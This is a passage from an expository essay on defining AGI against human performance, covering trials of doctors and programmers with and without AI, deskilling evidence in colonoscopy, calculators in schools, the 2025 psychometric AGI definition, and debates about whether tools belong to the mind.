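and aided people fall below the machine whenever d is larger than c. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that went both ways. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%, so d was 4 points larger than c. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%, so c was 17 points larger than d. People who were good at the task were apparently also good at telling when to trust the AI.

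These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that the typical one was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. The average effect of combining people with AI was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. This is weak evidence, because neither figure is clearly different from zero and no study varied the feedback experimentally. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the average in the original analysis is a fixed fact about people.

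### Doctors with language models

Medicine has the most informative recent trials, since several report all three scores. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial that started the discussion, which took place in late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Graders marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

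The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own, and many had hardly used the model before. Some of the 16-point gap between the doctors and GPT-4 may therefore be due to the doctors' poor prompts rather than to their ignoring good answers.

In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of cases but had 70 doctors paste each one into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own opinion and then compared it with theirs. Some doctors saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did clearly better than doctors with ordinary resources. The transcripts also suggested that when doctors answered first, the model's opinion, which was meant to be independent, shifted towards what they had written.

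Qazi and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*). The course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the model's mistakes, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. In the most recent of these trials, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

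| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the first three use a marking scheme for reasoning, the last counts how often the right diagnosis was among the top three, and Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone. Within each row, though, the order is the same. The later trials overturn the finding that doctors gain almost nothing from a language model, and support the finding that the model does better without them. The model's lead over doctors using it was small enough to be chance only in the trial by Everett and colleagues.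 As late as October 2026, Sánchez's review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concluded that AI had not improved doctors' open-ended diagnosis, but it treated the trial by Goh and colleagues as the only randomised one.

In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group were too sceptical of GPT-5 rather than too trusting. They answered first and then saw its suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Just one initially correct answer became incorrect after a wrong suggestion.

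All four trials used written cases that somebody had already tidied up, which probably favours the machine. Studies with real patients have more mixed results and rarely report all three scores. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, found the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of early emergency-room cases, against 50–55% for doctors working without it, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (2026). In 16 Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant led to better diagnostic notes and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures, according to ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026). *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of two Nigerian clinics, found that health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after seeing a model's feedback.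 They were only slightly more likely to follow advice that an on-site doctor agreed with than advice the doctor didn't agree with. If that is typical, many users can't tell good advice from bad, and being more willing to change their minds would not help them much.

### Deferring to the machine

An obvious objection is that the doctors did not have to overrule the model. A well-trained user who knew that GPT-5 scored 77% and doctors 37% could paste in the case, copy the answer and score 77%. On this view, the trials show that people have not yet learned to use a new tool.

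People seem able to learn this. Berger and colleagues used individual answers from three studies and found that participants came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, if the task let them notice that it was better. Doctors often get no such signal, or get it months later. Training doesn't fully solve the problem either. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of it and still finished 11.5 points behind the model, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy.

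If the training worked perfectly and users copied every answer, c and d would both be zero. No machine could then surpass people who could use it, but the people would be redundant, as in the "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence.

The more attractive option is to overrule the machine only when it is wrong. This could have helped in Pakistan, where doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said that these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor who could recognise such cases in advance would do better than both the model and other doctors, as the people classifying birds did.

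But this gets harder as machines improve. A machine that is right 77% of the time leaves a person 23 errors to correct in every hundred answers. One that is right 99% of the time leaves only one, so a person who catches that error but wrongly overrules the machine twice does worse than someone who copies every answer. The person has to become more reliable at spotting errors as the errors become rarer and probably subtler. Even correspondence chess players, who have the best engines and days to check each move, now seldom find anything to correct.

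Whether a machine can surpass aided people therefore depends on what h(t) measures. If it is the score people actually get with the machine, a machine can exceed it, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 already have on some sets of written medical cases. No machine can exceed h(t) if it is the best score people could get by using the machine perfectly. A definition of AGI that compares machines with people who have current tools would need to specify which score it means. Under the first, a machine could qualify partly because people are stubborn or badly trained, then stop qualifying if they learned to copy its answers.

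## When people stop working without the tool

A definition of AGI could avoid this choice by comparing machines with people who don't use them. This works only if the ability of people without the tool stays roughly constant and can be measured. Both conditions become doubtful once nearly everyone uses the tool.

People tested without one tool almost always have others. A pupil without a calculator has paper, a doctor without AI has a camera and a screen, and a programmer without AI has a search engine. Their scores are therefore closer to h(y), the level for a fixed year y just before the new tool spread, than to h0. Later inventions are not supposed to change h(y), but fixing the year fixes only the tools, and later inventions may have changed the people who take the test today.

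People may stop working without the tool because they have lost the skill. This lowers the human level, and researchers can detect the loss by testing the same people before and after they adopt the tool. People who train after the tool arrives may never learn the skill. That also lowers the level, but only a comparison between generations would reveal it, because no individual gets worse. Others may still be able to work without the tool but refuse to. Refusal needn't lower anyone's ability, but the people who still agree to be tested are an unusual sample, so researchers can't tell what the level is for ordinary workers.

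### Calculators in schools

Early experiments on calculators typically compared mathematics classes that used them with classes that didn't, testing students before and after. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980) reviewed 34 studies and found that calculators helped with computation, especially when students could also use them in the final test. It found little sign that calculators helped students understand concepts.

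A test with calculators measures the student and the calculator together, so only a test without them can show whether the student's own arithmetic has suffered. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills or even improved them, except in fourth grade (age nine or ten), where prolonged use seemed to hold average students back. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that students who had calculators in both lessons and tests improved at computation and problem solving. On tests without calculators the results were mixed, but she found no harm to students' skills.

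A later study by Jamaal Young covers classroom technology more broadly. It combined three decades of meta-analyses and found that technologies that help students compute raised achievement most, according to *A thirty-year look at studies on computer-assisted math*, a summary from NCM, Sweden's national centre for mathematics education. The finding is hard to interpret without knowing which students could use the technology during the test.

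So the fear that calculators would destroy arithmetic has little support, at least over the length of a school experiment. But most of these students were still learning to calculate on paper, so the experiments show that a skill can survive a tool while schools still teach it. After calculators became cheap, most schools stopped teaching students to find square roots by hand and to multiply with a table of logarithms. Someone who left school in 2000 probably never learned these skills, so a study that followed that person from childhood would find no decline. Yet adults today would presumably do much worse than adults in 1960 at finding a square root to six figures on paper.

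Exam rules also affect what anyone can find out about how well people work without a tool. The SAT, the main American college admissions test, first allowed calculators in 1994. It added a no-calculator section in 2016 but dropped it when the test moved to computers in 2023 and 2024, and candidates now have an on-screen graphing calculator throughout. England, by contrast, banned calculators in its national tests for 11-year-olds from 2014. Pupils there also take one of their three GCSE mathematics papers, at about 16, without a calculator.

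England can therefore still measure how well its children calculate on paper, and its tests cover nearly the whole age group because they are compulsory. SAT scores no longer measure this, so they might not show a decline in American teenagers' written arithmetic.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

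*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. During a trial at these centres, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the system.

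The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI system arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. A heavier workload is harder to rule out as a cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the extra work might explain the result.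 Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, so three months of part-time help from AI is unlikely to have erased much of what they knew. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they could still find the adenomas but weren't looking as hard. A reminder might then be enough to restore their attention, whereas a lost skill would need practice. A study of routine work can't distinguish between these explanations, because the score falls in both cases.

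Other doctors responded in letters to the journal. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". When AI is used to detect adenomas, a doctor may focus less on each frame and more on whether the camera has covered the whole bowel. They compared this to using calculators and autopilot, and thought it would become unsafe only if hospitals let the ability to work without AI disappear. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might wait for the machine's markings and never learn to search well. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

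Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested the hypothesis more directly in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not comparable with the Polish ones.

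| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland the last two columns cover the same three months, because the system was on some days and off others. In Norway neither group changed significantly between the first column and the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps in the last phase than in the first, but nearly all of the increase disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The trial also would not have detected a decline limited to polyps smaller than 5 mm.

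*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence from a single Japanese centre, which installed AI in half of its examination units and tracked detection from 2021 to 2023. Doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI seemed to do better. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura suggests that these doctors may have learned from the system, but thinks the studies of skill loss differ too much in length, patients and methods to settle the question.

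The Polish result now looks like a real fall in the detection rate, though the cause is uncertain and there is no good evidence that it is typical. But wherever unaided performance did fall, comparing it with aided performance would exaggerate the tool's benefit. In the months after the system arrived, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without, so AI appeared to add about three points (a difference small enough to be chance). Yet the aided rate was three points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect partly explains the large benefits of AI in earlier randomised trials, where doctors in the control group may also have grown used to the tool.

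A comparison between people and a machine working alone could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a machine could do the whole examination and find adenomas in 25% of these patients. It would have done worse than the Polish doctors did without AI in November 2021 and better than they did without AI a few months later, even though the machine had not improved.

### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

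METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that they worked on 246 real tasks from open-source software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Without AI, they could still use search engines. METR paid them $150 an hour.

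Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were free to ignore the AI whenever it didn't help, but apparently couldn't tell when it wasn't helping.

METR found the slowdown with the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and among developers who already knew their projects very well. More important here, METR could run the trial at all because the developers agreed to do a random half of their work without AI. There were already some signs that such trials would get harder to run. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and one said they were unlikely to join another study like it because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their tasks.

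Becker and colleagues also foresaw the problem that Budzyń and colleagues describe. Developers who use AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, and AI will then appear to speed them up even if they are no faster with it than before. The trial did not measure whether this happened.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. Six months later, it concluded that the results were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the trial probably underestimated the speedup because many of the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were not in it.

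More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Others accepted tasks but didn't finish them if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

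Leaving even one task out of a trial can greatly distort the results. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and AI seems to save no time.

Lower pay is another possible explanation, because METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks the cut contributed, but judges from its interviews and surveys that the main reason was developers' higher expectations of AI. The developers' comments fit this. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

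Refusing to work without AI isn't evidence that the developers had become worse programmers, since people can dislike working without a tool and still be able to do it. But the trial can't rule out a decline in skill either, because anyone who had become dependent on AI had a good reason to stay away. The refusals could also bias an estimate of what programmers can do alone in either direction. The estimate would be too high if the people who refused were the most dependent on AI, and too low if they were strong programmers who found working without AI tedious.

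METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter experiments at higher pay, which might persuade more people to go without AI for a while. It could set everyone's tasks instead of letting them choose, so that nobody could withhold tasks that AI is good at, though the work would be less realistic. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but it expects this would put off even more people.

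Surveys avoid the refusals because people can answer questions without giving up AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Respondents had to estimate how fast they would be without AI, which the developers in that trial had got wrong. The longer people work only with AI, the less they have to base that estimate on.

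### Old scores or present-day people

There are two ways to find a fixed-date level. One is to use scores that people achieved in the year in question. These scores don't fall if people later lose the skill or refuse to work without the tool. But they exist only for tasks that somebody measured at the time, and they may be impossible to check. For example, sources disagree about how long human computers took to calculate one artillery trajectory, and those people are no longer around to settle the question. A task invented this year to test a new AI model has no old scores.

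The alternative is to give present-day people the tools of the earlier year. This works for new tasks, but the result depends on who the people are and how recently they have practised. If they have lost skills or never learned them, they will score lower than people would have in that year. A machine could then pass the test because people had changed, and the claim that it had reached the human level of that year would be false.

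Researchers can correct for some of this with money or training. Enough money would probably bring back most programmers who dislike working without AI, and practice would probably restore a rusty skill. Someone who never learned the skill would need a course, perhaps a long one, and would then no longer be typical of people today. People are less likely to refuse short psychological tests that forbid tools, because they don't have to give up their usual way of working for weeks, but skill loss and gaps in training can still affect the results.

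Institutions could also keep measuring how well people perform without the tool while they still have the skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record doctors' performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI off. England already does something similar for arithmetic by requiring every child to learn it and take a test without a calculator. Programming has no equivalent, so each new comparison with programmers working without AI depends on who is willing to take part.

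## Testing minds without tools: the 2025 psychometric definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to compare machines with people while keeping most tools out of the test. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its AGI Score combines results from the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people, and runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

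"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Researchers built the theory by giving many people a wide range of tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, the two tests may depend on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

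Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten, each worth 10% of the score.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Divide 15,267 by 721 | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
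| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number given two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3% | 3% |
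| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The theory is based on correlations found in people, which may not hold for machines. For example, people's on-the-spot reasoning predicts their performance on many other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this carries over to AI, which is one reason they give every ability the same weight.

### How a score is built

Arithmetic is worth two of the ten points for mathematics. A model gets one point for calculations with numbers of up to five digits, such as 2,405 × 61, and another for word problems about things like buying bags of pens. A model that scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a standard set of such word problems, gets both points, as long as it hasn't memorised the answers.

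Arithmetic is tested again under speed, where "number facility" is worth one point. The questions are easier (72 ÷ 2, or squaring a few small numbers), but the model has to be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and its time includes any "thinking" before the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got this point.

A model that is a million times faster than a person also gets one point. The same cap applies throughout the test, so a model can't make up for a poor memory with superhuman mathematics. ENIAC would have scored at most a point or two despite its speed.

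The human standard varies from test to test. For speed, it is the average well-educated adult. For science, a model gets full marks if it earns the top grade on Advanced Placement (AP) exams in two subjects, which American students take at the end of high school. That grade often puts a student in about the top fifth of test takers. For finding rules in patterns, full marks require the 90th percentile, so most people would not score 100% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and describe 100% as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test. They give no total for any actual person, although one would make 57% much easier to interpret.

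Adding up the points can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the definition for this, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% and still be unable to form any long-term memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. A stricter formula would multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage.

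These totals are dated, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. Totals for newer models are hard to find, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model, since the definition is a list of tasks and not a fixed set of questions, but graders may disagree about what counts as a pass. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimated in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, that there is a 50% chance that some model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

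### Which tools the test forbids

The instructions for arithmetic include the words "Tools disabled", so a model can't use a calculator or write a program. Models also can't use tools in the tests of common sense, textual working memory, long-term memory storage and hallucination (stating false information as fact). But they can search the web for questions about current affairs, such as who is president of the United States. The instructions for many other tests don't mention tools.

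Hendrycks and colleagues explain the bans by describing "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model that can't remember last week's conversation can reread a transcript, if the transcript is short enough to process at once. A model that misremembers facts can look them up. They think such workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task depends on weeks of experience. They also think that looking up facts is no substitute for learning from experience.

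The ban on tools makes a large difference to the total. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations and none of the ten for long-term memory storage. If it had gotten full marks on both by using search and a file of notes, it would have scored 71% instead of 57%. The 71% is an upper limit, because some of the memory tests involve faces and voices, which GPT-5 might have handled badly even with notes.

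It is less clear what the person in the comparison may use. Few adults can divide 15,267 by 721 in their heads, but many can do it on paper. A language model has something similar to paper even when its tools are off, because it can write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering. It is debatable whether this text is a tool or part of the model's mind, but a person without paper would be at a disadvantage.

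Some of the human standards already include tools. Students may use calculators in the AP physics and chemistry exams, so a model has to match the grades of people who had calculators. The visual tests require pictures and short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, and no one can produce a video without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that making complicated images is often "a tool-assisted skill" for people. They include it anyway because they consider turning abstract ideas into images a critical part of general intelligence "in the modern era".

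Some of the memory tests might be hard for people too. In one, the model sees a set of 10 to 20 words and has to name at least 90% of them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. An adult would probably fail without trying to memorise the words, and would write them down if they were needed. In another sample question, the model has to recall a grocery list, which people often write down too.

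So the definition mostly measures something close to h0, the unaided human level, but not consistently. To be consistent, it would have to drop the tests that people can't do without tools, or specify which tools people may use for each test.

### The adult of 1800

A well-educated adult of 1800 would do badly on this test, so banning tools doesn't give a fixed standard, even though it stops new inventions from raising scores directly. One biology question asks for the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration, and physicists didn't discover the electron until 1897. Other questions ask about the end of the Cold War and the Big Five personality traits. Someone from 1800 would lose most of the eight points for science, social science, history and culture. Another point depends on moving a computer mouse quickly.

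Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills people have learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. The adult of 1800 had different crystallised intelligence from an adult today, and scores on tests of fluid intelligence have changed as well. In many countries, IQ scores rose through much of the twentieth century, with some of the largest gains on the pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues use these puzzles to test reasoning and grade models by percentile, so the same number of correct answers can earn different marks depending on when the comparison group took the test.

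Human-level ability also depends on age, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19, while knowledge holds steady or keeps growing for much longer. A typical 60-year-old's speed would therefore be easier for a machine to match than a typical student's, but the 60-year-old's knowledge would be harder to match.

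Freezing the questions and human scores at their 2025 versions would prevent most of these changes, including any caused by a decline in unaided skill as people come to rely on AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues want graders to use the best tests available at the time, partly because AI companies sometimes train their models on questions from existing tests. That is a good reason to change the questions, but changing them makes a 2025 score harder to compare with one from 2028.

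*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" don't specify which people, which tasks, or under what conditions of access and effort. Hendrycks and colleagues are unusually specific about the tasks, but less so about the people, and least of all about what those people may use.

### Krakauer's case for testing with tools

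Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, objects to any testing without tools. Modern AI models use search engines and programs that run code, and he compares testing them without these to measuring a literate person's intelligence by "forbidding them to write anything down". He thinks the people they are compared with should have their usual tools too.

Krakauer argues mainly from history. The human brain has not evolved substantially since the end of the Palaeolithic, he writes, and most of what makes human thinking distinctive came later, including mathematics, writing and science. People became more capable by accumulating tools and institutions that took over part of the work of thinking. If we remove all of these from the comparison, we are left with a human who has never done algebra. Krakauer concludes that intelligence belongs to "the expanded individual-tool system".

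This argument overstates the case against Hendrycks and colleagues, because their test bans tools but still measures much of what people have learned from their culture, under general knowledge, reading and mathematics. A person who learned algebra at school can still do it without a notebook. Human computers also learned rules that other people had invented, and they still knew those rules when they put down their pencils.

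In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI models, using the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks to calculate how much of the variation between models a single factor could explain. On a set of five benchmarks, it explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% for those released in the following six months. He interprets the drop as a sign that companies had started to build more specialised models and to hand some kinds of work over to tools.

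Each period included only seven models, so the fall could easily be due to which models were included. The explanation is also uncertain. Krakauer writes that these benchmarks were designed to test models without tools, so a calculator or search engine could not have raised the scores directly. The tools might have influenced what companies trained their models to do, but the correlations can't show that, and his historical argument doesn't depend on them.

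### Otto's notebook

Krakauer cites the philosopher Andy Clark, who has argued for decades that the mind is not confined to the brain. Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for this in their 1998 article *The Extended Mind*. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too.

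Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her. They reason that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside, an idea now known as the parity principle. One of their examples comes from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about a third of a second, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about a second. If a brain implant did the fast rotation, we would call it thinking, so they see no reason to call it something else when the player presses a button.

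Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to every tool. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this is necessary. They expected that the internet would not meet these conditions for most people.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the argument's best-known critics, object that Otto's notebook affects his thinking but isn't therefore part of it. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil must think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. They also argue that ink marks have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Finally, they point out that people tend to recall the first and last items on a list best, while notebooks show no such pattern, and they argue that because of such differences,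 a science of memory covering both would explain little about either.

Clark replied that a pencil, like a neuron, can be part of a system that does arithmetic even though it can't do arithmetic by itself. He also argued that an alien that recalled every item on a list equally well would still have a memory, although people don't recall lists that way. This seems right if "memory" means whatever lets someone use information later, and wrong if it means the particular thing psychologists study in people. Much of the dispute is about which meaning matters.

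The same dispute arises over AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a model could get a long-term memory from an added module that keeps adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They would consider notes in a separate file a workaround. Someone who accepts the parity principle would ask why the location matters if the model always has the file, reads it when necessary and remembers as much as it would with the module. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that notes don't work as well, because a model has to absorb a long project rather than look up facts about it. Researchers could test this by giving one model notes and another a memory module and having both work on the same project for a month. If the notes worked equally well, the case for banning them would be much weaker.

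In a 2025 paper, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark applies his view to current AI systems. He argues that people have always been hybrid thinkers, and that fears that AI will make them stupid resemble Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. He cites evidence that human Go players began making more original moves after machines surpassed them. But he thinks people will need to get better at judging when to trust an AI system. This is harder than deciding whether to trust a notebook like Otto's, because Otto wrote his notebook himself, while an AI system can give people answers they have never checked.

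If an AI system can become part of a person's mind, then asking whether it surpasses that person means comparing a part with the whole. This would support the argument that no machine can surpass people who are free to use it.

The extended mind argument also can't determine which test to use. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, a doctor measuring how far his disease has progressed should test him without it, while someone deciding whether he can live alone should let him keep it. Both results can be right, but it would be a mistake to use either one for the other purpose.

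### An exam with the internet

In *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2016) proposes an exam that allows more tools. A machine competes against three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking all four the same questions, which they choose to favour the humans. A judge then scores the answers without knowing who wrote them. The machine passes if it beats at least two of the students.

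The students and the machine all have full access to the internet, but none of them may consult other people. The human standard is therefore close to h(t), the current aided level, but for people much more specialised than a typical well-educated adult. In a November 2025 copy of the page, about 2,800 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that a machine would pass before 2040.

When the question opened in December 2016, the internet gave students search engines, reference works and some mathematical software. Now it also gives them AI systems. The rules assume that the machine taking the exam is not available online, so students can't ask it for its answers. But the rules don't stop them from asking a rival system or an earlier version of the same machine.

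This makes the exam harder as AI improves. Suppose the machine would get 90 points out of 100, and the best public system would get 88. Students who copied the public system's answers would also get 88, and those who spotted a few of its mistakes might get 91. The machine could then fail, even though it would easily beat any graduate student limited to the internet of 2016. The exam would mostly compare the machine with other AI systems, plus whatever the students could add.

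A machine that anyone can use online is another problem, because the students are assumed not to have access to it. The organisers would have to block it or test it before its release. Blocking one system while allowing its closest competitors would be a strange way to define the human level, but allowing everything would bring back the argument that people can always match a machine by using it.

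### What question each test answers

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues is most useful for finding what a model lacks. A developer who sees 10% for mathematics and 0% for long-term memory storage knows what to work on, whereas a test that allowed search and notes might hide the memory problem. The total score also roughly indicates whether the model alone has an educated adult's range of abilities.

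The kind of test Krakauer wants would compare what a model can do with the tools it normally uses to what people can do with theirs. That would be more useful to an employer than a test without tools, since an employer has no reason to take tools away from either. But the results would depend on which tools the testers chose and on the software connecting the model to them, and would go out of date as the tools changed.

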